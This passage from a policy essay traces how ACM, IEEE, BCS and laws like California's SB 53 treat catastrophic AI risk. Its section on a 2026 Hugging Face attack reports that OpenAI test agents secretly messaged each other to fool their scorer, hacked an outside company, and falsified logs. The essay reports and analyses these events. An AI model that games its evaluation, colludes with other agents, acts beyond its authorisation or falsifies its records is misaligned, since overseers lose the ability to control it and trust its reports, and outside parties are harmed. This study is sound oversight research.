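Each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Professional bodies' standards can enter the law through this requirement, but a developer does not have to adopt any particular one. It could comply by naming ISO/IEC 42001 and explaining how it uses that standard, without citing any IEEE document. Developers do not yet have much to incorporate, because no standards organisation has published a detailed standard for catastrophic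 AI risk.

A developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it firmly promises in the framework to follow a standard, breaking that promise is therefore unlawful. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

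*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examined the law a year after it passed. According to the report, the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, but gives public bodies the power to check what the companies say. The aim is to produce evidence on which legislators can base later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

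The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law. It shows that California officials were still working out which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to sort reports of incidents. Deciding which companies to cover is difficult because better training methods can produce a very capable model with fewer calculations than the threshold. Meanwhile, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so some risks that had been hypothetical when the law passed were now well documented.

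Ziosi and colleagues considered SB 53 a critical first step but concluded that California needed a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which might lead to the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009. Some of them have since gone to work for organisations with a stake in SB 53. One contributor is now at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

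## 2023 to 2026: computing societies on extinction risk and on rogue agents

Computing professionals began arguing in public in 2023 about whether AI could wipe out humanity, two years before loss of control appeared in both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

### The extinction statement and the BCS letter

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour.

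Hinton and Bengio had also signed the much milder open letter of January 2015. Nobody could sensibly sign the one-sentence statement of 2023 without accepting that extinction was a real possibility, but signatories did not have to accept much else. The statement contained no probability or proposal, and the heads of the AI companies could sign it and keep building more capable models.

Eight days later, BCS began collecting signatures for its own letter, which it wrote to counter "AI doom". Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,370 people, including company founders, chief executives and academics, had signed by the time BCS published it on 18 July. The signatories included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, and Scott Cadzow, who chaired a group on securing AI at the European standards body ETSI.

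The letter, which is still on the BCS website, begins by asserting that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The signatories then predicted that AI would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about developing and using it. They applied that condition only to the benefits and gave no reason for ruling out the threat. Many who signed the extinction statement could have agreed with them if they had written that AI would not threaten humanity if people made the right decisions.

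In the rest of the letter, the signatories said they wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI roles, with a robust code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation. Rashik Parmar, BCS's chief executive, said the technology community did not believe in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". He also went further than the letter by suggesting that "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI. ACM had rejected licences for software engineers in 1999.

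BCS proposed a remedy that was more specific than anything in the extinction statement, but it addressed a different danger. BCS wanted regulation to cover how people use AI, "not the technology itself". Regulating use is sensible if the worry is a careless bank or hospital, because the same model can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. But it does little about a model that gets out of control while its developer is still testing it, when there may be no customer to regulate.

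BCS also opposed the pause in AI development that Elon Musk and others had called for earlier in the year. Its technical advisers argued that some countries would ignore a pause and that bad actors would gain an advantage. Much the same objection applies to licensing, since a British licence would not bind a developer in another country. But licensing would burden a company much less than stopping work, so those who refused to take part would gain less.

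BCS still recommends that AI practitioners register with a professional body and ideally become chartered. In support of this, it commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults. According to the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, and 75% would trust an IT professional more if they were on a public register. Few people are likely to object to standards if the cost is not mentioned. Respondents agreed less about who should be in charge, with only half choosing an independent body such as BCS.

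### What ACM and IEEE adopted

On 27 June 2023, between the two statements, ACM's technology policy arm issued principles for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code). In the introduction, it warned that these systems could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm would probably not be enough. The introduction appears in *GenAI* (2023), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

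ACM's code of ethics does not mention catastrophe, so this was a change in what ACM was willing to publish. The principles themselves are more ordinary. Four were new and covered limits on use, ownership, control over personal data, and correctability. ACM adapted another four from a 2022 statement, on transparency, auditing, environmental impact, and security and privacy, and carried over five more unchanged. None of the new or adapted headings is about testing a model for dangerous abilities or keeping it under human control, although "limits on use" is broad and might include some of this.

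A short ACM briefing for policymakers followed that summer. According to ACM SIGAI's summary, it argued that rapid commercialisation posed large-scale risks to individuals, society and the planet, and that countries needed to respond quickly and together. It named harms including misinformation, cyberattacks and environmental damage. The briefing also called for controls in proportion to each product's risk, "with corresponding legal liability", according to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023). Unlike IEEE's superintelligence committee, which had asked nothing of governments in 2016, ACM asked for rules with penalties, though mainly against dangers other than superintelligence.

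After that, the volunteers on ACM's American policy committee mostly answered requests from the government, which was useful work but meant that officials largely chose the topics. ACM lists comments from December 2023 on federal agencies' use of AI, from February 2024 on secure software design and from April 2024 on privacy assessments.

In 2023, IEEE renewed its Global Initiative, the group that had produced *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE cited disinformation and its effect on politics and public trust as a reason for urgency. The initiative's leaders planned a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". The title suggests they wanted to talk less about risk, just as many AI researchers were starting to talk about it more.

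IEEE-USA, which handles public policy for IEEE's American members, adopted a position on governing AI that covers large language models. The "unique threats" it associated with these models were mistakes in logic and mathematics, incorrect or impossible images, and hurtful biases. It recommended guardrails before and after a model's release. Developers could use the same guardrails against catastrophic misuse, but a reader would not think of that from these examples.

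The clearest reference to catastrophe in IEEE's own work is still the scope of P3395, the unfinished standard on safeguards for AI models. The working group's first white paper, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), instead gave significant attention to the stability of global infrastructure. Marina Cortês, who chairs the group, and her colleagues worried that many connected AI components could make the world too dependent on cloud computing. They also examined the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world.

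A collapse of that kind could be catastrophic even if no one misused AI and no system resisted its operators. Engineers also know how to study it, because power grids and telephone networks fail in similar ways. That may be why the group started there.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

AAAI asked researchers about AGI again sixteen years after its panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and published the results in March 2025 in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (roughly, training bigger networks of the existing kind on more data) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

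When asked to choose, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But 70% disagreed with halting AGI research until researchers had fully developed ways to keep AGI systems safe and under control. Because people chose whether to answer, these percentages may not represent the field as a whole.

The majority's doubt about scaling has held up poorly. By 2026, AI systems could produce mathematical proofs and complete day-long programming jobs, largely because developers had enlarged the kind of networks the respondents had in mind and added much more training by trial and error. Someone could still argue that the result isn't AGI, or that the extra training was a new approach. Even so, a professional body that planned around the survey would have expected much weaker systems by now.

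### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices to find out why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

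OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. It had also mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found they could leave each other messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers they were supposed to find. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any answer reached in an unintended way. So they worked together to fool the scoring program. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

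The attack grew out of this project. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers about how the scorer worked, which seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers. About 700 agents took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

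The agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing they did required hating people or wanting to escape. Ten years earlier, IEEE's superintelligence committee had warned of a similar danger, that a system far more capable than these agents might seize control of the mechanism that rewards it.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found some false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, all on a small scale and apparently aimed at the scorer, not at human investigators. This is a problem for standards like IEEE 7001, whose higher levels for accident investigators depend on logs, because a log is good evidence only if the system it describes cannot rewrite it.

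The three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week, leaving out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove confidential information from their report. They wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also read more than a thousand unedited transcripts, so the basic account of what happened is reliable.

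In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its own assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel said the most immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could stop the next one.

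Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, pointed out that aviation and medicine had learned to manage serious risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. Lu thought that AI developers should adapt these methods, but that the methods might not be enough for more capable agents.

### BCS returns to the subject

Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, raised the problem of rogue agents at a software conference in Edinburgh on 24 September. She argued that people who work on AI needed qualifications, codes and oversight like those for doctors, lawyers and architects. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, reported that Logan referred to several recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

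In 2023, BCS's chief executive dismissed the idea of robot overlords. In 2026 its deputy president, Logan, cited the misbehaviour of AI agents to argue for nearly the same remedy as before. Logan is not reported to have said that AI threatened humanity's survival or that the 2023 letter was wrong.

Logan also presented a new survey of BCS members, in which 35% named AI as the biggest skills gap and seven in ten put it in their top three. Four out of five wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification. The skills they mentioned ranged from building agents to having the judgement to question an AI system's output.

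These figures are good evidence that BCS members want training. They have little bearing on the Hugging Face attack, because most organisations with a skills gap are trying to use AI products, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside the company that built them. Better professional practice at OpenAI might well have helped with the mistakes the UN panel called basic, since a competent engineer can check that test exercises are possible and that supposedly isolated programs cannot communicate. The panel's deeper worry is harder to address with a qualification, because nobody yet knows how to train agents to follow their instructions reliably, so there is no method to test candidates on.

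The duty to report danger is a more promising subject for a professional code. On the day of the speech, the Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had also broken into a national store of healthcare data in June. OpenAI said it had discovered this only in August, and O'Sullivan reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how long it had taken to tell Australia. IEEE's code already requires members to promptly disclose dangers to the public, but this requirement cannot ensure that they detect those dangers sooner.

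ACM, IEEE and IEEE-USA do not appear to have responded publicly to the Hugging Face attack by early December 2026. One of ACM's councils has raised a related concern, warning that AI agents are acting without legal accountability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately discussed creating a safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026).

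Little can be concluded from the societies' silence, because only five months have passed since the attack, and ACM's principles on generative AI came out about seven months after ChatGPT. A deputy president can give a speech without waiting for a committee. But the societies had been asking their members for years to speak up about danger, and this attack was unusually well documented.

### The AI assurance consortium

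BCS also has a practical project in AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is safe and works as intended, and telling other people the result. In September 2025 DSIT, the British government's technology department, published a policy paper, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), with plans to turn this work into a profession. DSIT counted 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and thought it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. The trade association techUK has mentioned sixfold growth over a decade, about a third of the growth DSIT forecast, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

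The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, for an initial year. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. BCS lists the other founding organisations as the British Standards Institute, the national accreditation service UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards expert Adam Leon Smith are members as individuals. techUK runs a separate group that advises on behalf of industry.

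BCS describes five pieces of work for the first year:

- a framework of the skills that people who assess AI need
- a voluntary code of ethics for them, with a process for registration
- a statement of what information they need from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how assurance could become a formally recognised profession.

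According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the first three were under way by September. The consortium does not seem to have published a finished version of any of them since. techUK noted that the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

The consortium's code would apply to the people who inspect AI, whereas Parmar had wanted licences for those who create it. The nearest equivalent in the history of boilers is the National Board, which brought the inspectors together. Those inspectors had ASME's code to enforce, but an AI assessor, like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, would often have only the developer's own rules to check against.

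The code will be voluntary, but companies could still come under pressure to follow it. techUK reported that investors were asking for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers were taking it into account, and that buyers were increasingly writing AI governance into contracts. Insurers and customers helped make engineering standards binding in a similar way. This pressure will probably work best on companies that need outside customers to trust a particular product, and less well on a developer testing a new model privately.

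Access may turn out to be the hardest part. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was AI assurance work, although there was no professional register for the three people who carried it out to join. A code of ethics could settle in advance whether assessors may accept money from a developer or let it edit their findings, but it could not guarantee them access to the developer's records. Wijk and colleagues saw the transcripts because OpenAI agreed to share them, and a registered assessor would have needed the same permission.

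## What drove the changes of position

Government demand contributed to the changes but cannot explain all of them. The British government's plans for AI assurance helped bring about the consortium that BCS now leads, but IEEE launched its Global Initiative in 2016, seven years before the European Commission requested AI standards. Five causes are plausible, and each should have left different evidence.

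| If the cause was | Bodies should have acted | They should have written mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI | Soon after AI gained striking new abilities | What the new systems could do |
| Outside advocates | Once advocates had joined their committees | The dangers the advocates already worked on |
| Government demand | After an official request, or when they expected one | Whatever officials needed |
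| Competition for authority | When another group might take over the field | Problems their own members could solve |
| Public incidents | In the months after an accident or scandal | The kind of harm it caused |

This is a rough test because there are only a few bodies and the causes affect one another. For example, more capable AI leads to more incidents and more worried officials.

### Advances in AI

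The IEEE Standards Association announced its initiative in April 2016. The general progress of neural networks over the previous few years is a more likely influence than the match that March in which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The match can hardly have been the cause, since IEEE would not have organised a worldwide programme in a few weeks.

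Progress in AI shaped IEEE's standard on transparency. Alan Winfield, who chaired the standard's working group, appeared before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) records that a member brought up a famous AlphaGo move that nobody could explain, and Winfield agreed that the program failed his test of transparency. He thought people should not use such systems where a failure could cause serious harm.

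Advances in AI explain ACM's revision less well. In Communications of the ACM, the drafters wrote that they were updating the code because computing technology had changed enormously since 1992 and had become part of everyday life. Their first draft had new material on infrastructure, discrimination and open-source software, but no clause on AI. They did not say they were addressing concerns about algorithms that emerge from machine learning until the second draft.

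OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the timing best. Within ten months, ACM had issued its principles for generative AI, BCS had published its open letter, and IEEE had approved P3395, its project on safeguards for AI models. The release probably explains why ACM and BCS both made statements in 2023, but not why ACM warned of catastrophic harm while BCS denied that AI threatened humanity.

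### Outside advocates

IEEE's superintelligence chapter is the strongest evidence for the influence of outsiders, since people who already worked on the problem wrote most of it.

IEEE's own managers started with other aims. Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE's standards arm, launched the initiative. He wrote in IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* that IEEE wanted to get beyond "both the fear and the uncritical admiration" of intelligent machines, and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation and reduce fear. Those aims did not obviously require a chapter on machines that resist being switched off.

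Karachalios did care about catastrophe, though. He had a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety, and he told the Lords about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who ignored his computers when they reported an American attack in September 1983. Karachalios said people must always be able to overrule their machines, or "there is not much future for us". This is a concern about human control, but Petrov's computers only gave a false alarm and did not prevent him from overruling them.

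The advocates stood to gain from IEEE's name because an engineering society could make AI risk a more respectable subject. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), by the philosopher Huw Price, a cofounder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the strong pressure on scientists to stay within accepted ideas. People who study an unfashionable danger can lose standing. In *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Ito (2018) recalled thinking of IEEE as a place for practical standards and rigorous journals, and being surprised that it promoted ethics.

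A small group can have a large effect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community relied on close networks and had an outsized influence on policy. IEEE's superintelligence committee had only six listed members. The scope of P3395 may also reflect a small group's influence, because its four risks match the headings that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety used in an overview of catastrophic risks in June 2023, three months before IEEE approved the project.

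Outsiders also influenced IEEE's work on near-term harms. John Havens, the initiative's executive director, had been an executive at a large public relations firm and had written *Hacking Happiness*, according to the World Economic Forum's *John C. Havens*. That background may help explain why *Ethically Aligned Design* had "Prioritizing Human Wellbeing" in its subtitle.

However, outside money did not guarantee attention to catastrophe, since the US machine learning study that Open Philanthropy funded left out loss of control.

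Advocates also prompted professional bodies that disagreed with them to act. BCS wrote its 2023 letter to counter their warnings, and Karachalios wanted to calm people's fears. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) likewise described national and international organisations setting up expert committees in response to public fears about AI. Advocates who frighten the public may get a professional body to act without convincing it that the danger is real.

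### Government demand

Professional bodies issued AI principles without waiting for governments to act. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a count of 117 documents on AI principles published between 2015 and 2020, and research and professional organisations were among the first to issue them.

The engineering bodies may have acted because they expected regulation. When a member of the Lords committee contrasted "hard" measures, such as data protection law, with softer ones, Karachalios replied, "We are making the soft approach before the hard approach comes."

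Karachalios and Winfield seem to have been preparing for regulation rather than trying to prevent it. Karachalios asked the Lords to make human oversight of critical systems compulsory. Winfield wanted an AI watchdog and thought the law should enforce standards for safety-critical systems. But they were speaking to legislators, who would probably have liked to hear this, and a cynic could still think IEEE hoped to avoid regulation. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) noted that companies may adopt voluntary rules for that purpose, and that Microsoft had urged governments to take their time.

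The content of the early documents also suggests some independence from governments. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues compared 112 AI ethics documents from 25 countries in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), counting professional organisations such as IEEE as NGOs. According to their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), governments wrote disproportionately about economic growth and jobs, while NGOs covered the widest range of ethical issues.

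Government demand mattered more later. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 because the European Commission had asked for standards, and ACM's American policy committee mostly answered official requests. These requests were largely about near-term harms, so they gave the bodies little reason to work on catastrophic risks.

### Competition for authority

In *The System of Professions* (1988), a study of groups such as doctors and lawyers, Abbott argued that professions develop by competing with one another for work. He used the term "jurisdiction" for "the link between a profession and its work" (quoted in Carrigan, 2023). Medicine, for example, extended its jurisdiction when people began to regard alcoholism and obesity as medical problems. To claim a problem, a profession has to diagnose it and offer a treatment.

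BCS fits this account well. Between 2023 and 2026, the problem it identified changed from irresponsible uses of AI to rogue agents, but it kept recommending professional standards, which it can supply itself. An organisation that started from the danger of rogue agents would probably have asked first for better ways to test and contain them. Still, BCS may sincerely believe that professional standards help with both problems, since it has held much the same view about the rest of computing.

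Abbott's theory also suggests why professional bodies have largely not addressed loss of control. The review *The system of professions* describes professions as competing over "solvable problems". An engineer can offer a client a bias audit or a data recorder, but nobody can yet offer a dependable way to control an AI system that is more capable than people, so a body that claimed this work would have no service to sell.

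There is less evidence that the bodies were competing with one another. In *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, published in The Conversation in 2018, ACM's president, Cherri Pancake, claimed jurisdiction for technology professionals, writing that "nobody else understands the systems as well". But she was addressing the public, and ACM was glad to let other societies adopt its code. Before joining IEEE's initiative, Winfield had helped the British Standards Institution write BS 8611, which he believed was the world's first published ethical standard for robots. Bodies that share experts can publish similar documents close together without being rivals.

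### Drawing the line around engineering

A profession can also protect its authority by deciding what counts as serious work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used the term boundary-work for scientists' habit of describing science in whatever way best separates it from a rival activity. They do this to expand their authority, exclude competitors or protect their independence.

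One of Gieryn's cases was a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences on whether the government should restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. The panel opposed restrictions, arguing that universities did basic research, which was separate from technology. But to justify public funding, it stressed how much technology depended on that research. Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, because science is both basic and useful.

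In 2008 IEEE Spectrum did what Gieryn calls boundary-work on superintelligence. Glenn Zorpette titled his introduction *Waiting for the Rapture*, which associated the subject with religion rather than science. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist in another of Gieryn's cases, had similarly promoted science by contrasting it with religion. No one had built a superintelligence by 2016, but that year IEEE's superintelligence committee redescribed the subject as an engineering problem by writing about objective functions, shutdown and a security flaw in the language C.

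*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) predicts that machine learning researchers will either expel questions about society from their field or expand the field to include them. IEEE published an example of each response, but the two came from different people. Zorpette never changed his mind in print, and the committee's members were already convinced.

Similar disputes continue over who is qualified to judge AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a common argument that AI safety researchers who don't write code cannot judge the risk, and replies that writing code does not make someone an expert on safety. The reply is right and also applies to professional bodies, whose members are mostly not safety specialists. Gieryn's idea explains how a subject becomes respectable better than it explains when, so it works best combined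 with an explanation based on the arrival of outside advocates.

### Public incidents

Deadly explosions led to the boiler laws, but no comparable AI accident preceded IEEE's initiative. Don Gotterbarn, who led ACM's revision, denied that scandals at technology companies had prompted it.

Incidents have had more influence since 2024, mostly by giving bodies examples. The P3395 working group studied the CrowdStrike failure within months, and BCS's deputy president used the Hugging Face attack to support a case BCS had been making for years. Incidents are probably not a strong cause, since the attack has so far led only to a speech.

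### Studies of motives

In *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) sorted the possible motives for publishing AI ethics documents into three pairs. An organisation may want to benefit society or gain an advantage. It may want to change its own practices or influence others, including legislators. It may want to look responsible or look like a leader. One organisation can have several of these motives at once.

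They gave IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as an example of a document that is hard to explain without some concern for society, citing IEEE's stated aim of putting human well-being first. In the 2020 paper they had also cited the document's length, 294 pages, and its range of subjects. This comes close to accepting IEEE's stated aim as its real one, and they acknowledged that they had no systematic method for inferring motives.

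The other motives are plausible too. Karachalios wrote that, from what he had been told, IEEE 7000 was the first IEEE standard to focus directly on applying ethical methods to technology. Organisations that want to be seen as leaders make claims like this, but that doesn't make the concern for society any less real.

### Whether positions on catastrophic risk changed

All of this assumes that the bodies changed their positions on advanced AI. They may instead have kept roughly the same view of catastrophic risk, or had no view, while writing rules about bias, privacy and transparency.

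Most of what they adopted before 2023 fits this second reading. ACM's 2018 code never mentions catastrophe, and IEEE left the superintelligence chapter out of the 2019 edition. Karachalios told the Lords that more than half of IEEE's new projects on AI ethics were about data. Other organisations made similar choices. Thilo Hagendorff's review of 21 sets of AI guidelines, cited by Schiff and colleagues, found that existential threats were generally missing.

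The evidence since 2023 is more mixed. ACM has acknowledged catastrophic risk, but only in a sentence of an introduction. IEEE has done so only in the scope of an unfinished standard, and four British academies only in a clause of a joint statement. BCS has not withdrawn its claim that AI is not an existential threat. So the second reading is probably more accurate for the institutions, although individual members and committees have moved much further.

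P3395 should be the best test of whether the bodies have changed position. If IEEE publishes it with specific requirements for keeping AI systems under human control, and people from outside the AI safety community vote for them, that would be strong evidence of a change. If the finished standard covers only reliability and infrastructure, the subjects of the group's first white paper, the bodies will have kept codifying the risks they already understood. They could no longer reasonably blame a lack of official interest, because the EU and California now require the largest developers to address catastrophic risk.

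IEEE's review records from 2018 and 2019 would also help. Evidence that reviewers objected to superintelligence as a subject would support the second reading, but a missed deadline would be little evidence of anyone's views. A professional body could also ask its members the same question about loss of control every few years. AAAI has come closest to doing this, but its 2009 panel was a small group its president chose, and its 2025 survey asked hundreds of volunteers different questions.

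## How far codes and standards constrain frontier developers

Professional bodies can reduce catastrophic risk only by influencing the few companies that train the most capable models. A company might use a published standard in its safety framework, get certified, or make a public promise. Its staff might refuse to break a code of ethics, or a court might judge the company's conduct against a standard.

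### Safety frameworks and certificates

Frontier developers cite published standards in their safety frameworks, but mainly for computer security. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed ISO/IEC 42001 and a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency, among the guidance it would follow where appropriate to prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind similarly based its security levels on work by RAND, a research institute. Developers could draw on engineers' decades of experience in keeping intruders out of computers, but they had no comparable standard for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

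Frontier developers assess their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold, selects safeguards and judges whether they are sufficient. The framework also covers increasing safeguards before internal use and further development, a stage at which IEEE 7001 requires very little. In this respect the company's own rules go further than the engineers' standards, but OpenAI can change them.

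OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which adapts parts of the first to specific regulatory obligations such as model reporting and incident response. OpenAI wrote it because of regulators, not professional bodies. The paper also describes the work of the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible between companies, countries and suppliers. OpenAI contributes to several standards efforts, so developers are helping to write the standards that others may later use to judge them.

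Certificates have had a narrower effect. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system, but the certificate sets no limit on how dangerous the company's models may be. Amazon's cloud division had announced its own certificate two months earlier, covering four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. That certificate is evidence about how Amazon runs Bedrock, but not about how other developers trained the models available through it.

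### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score each company on public evidence that it had kept them.

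OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A score of zero means that outsiders could not confirm that the company had kept its promise to protect its weights. The company may still have protected them, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies that had promised nothing, so it cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour; OpenAI, for example, might have done most of the same things without making any.

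The companies made these promises to a government, which could embarrass them or pass a law if they did nothing. A promise to follow a professional body's standard would probably be weaker, because the body has less power to do either.

### Employees who spoke up or left

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

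The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a cofounder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

They did not appeal to a code of ethics in the statement, and one would not have helped much. Emil Vlad had told IEEE's superintelligence committee that managers, not engineers, usually decide how much safety a product gets. In 2026 some of those managers said their competitors were effectively deciding for them. If an engineer refuses dangerous work, a colleague can do it, and if a whole company refuses, a rival can. A code for individuals could solve this only if nearly everyone capable of the work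 followed it, in every country where companies do that work.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 13 October, former employees of both companies told British MPs that they had left over safety, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

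According to reports, the people who resigned from AI developers relied on their own judgement of the danger and of their employers. They may have fully agreed with the ACM or IEEE code, and an engineer can follow a code without mentioning it. But a doctor who resigned over dangerous treatment would probably cite a doctor's professional duties. The reports on the AI resignations contain nothing similar, which is modest evidence that the people who resigned were not thinking about the codes.

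California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk may not be covered. California's older whistleblower law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, so it may not cover reports of an experiment that is dangerous but legal. Neither law gives employees a clear right to take evidence to a newspaper.

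### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta did not sue for negligence. A negligence suit could have been how a published standard finally affected a frontier developer, since judges in such cases may use standards to decide what reasonable care is.

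California Attorney General Bonta opens his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* by comparing OpenAI's conduct with its public assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

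If Bonta can prove that OpenAI misled people, the court need not first decide what precautions a careful AI developer would have taken. If a good standard for containing agents during tests had existed, the state could also have pointed to each precaution that OpenAI had skipped. IEEE SA describes its fail-safe standard only in general terms and does not mention laboratory tests of agents that can hack.

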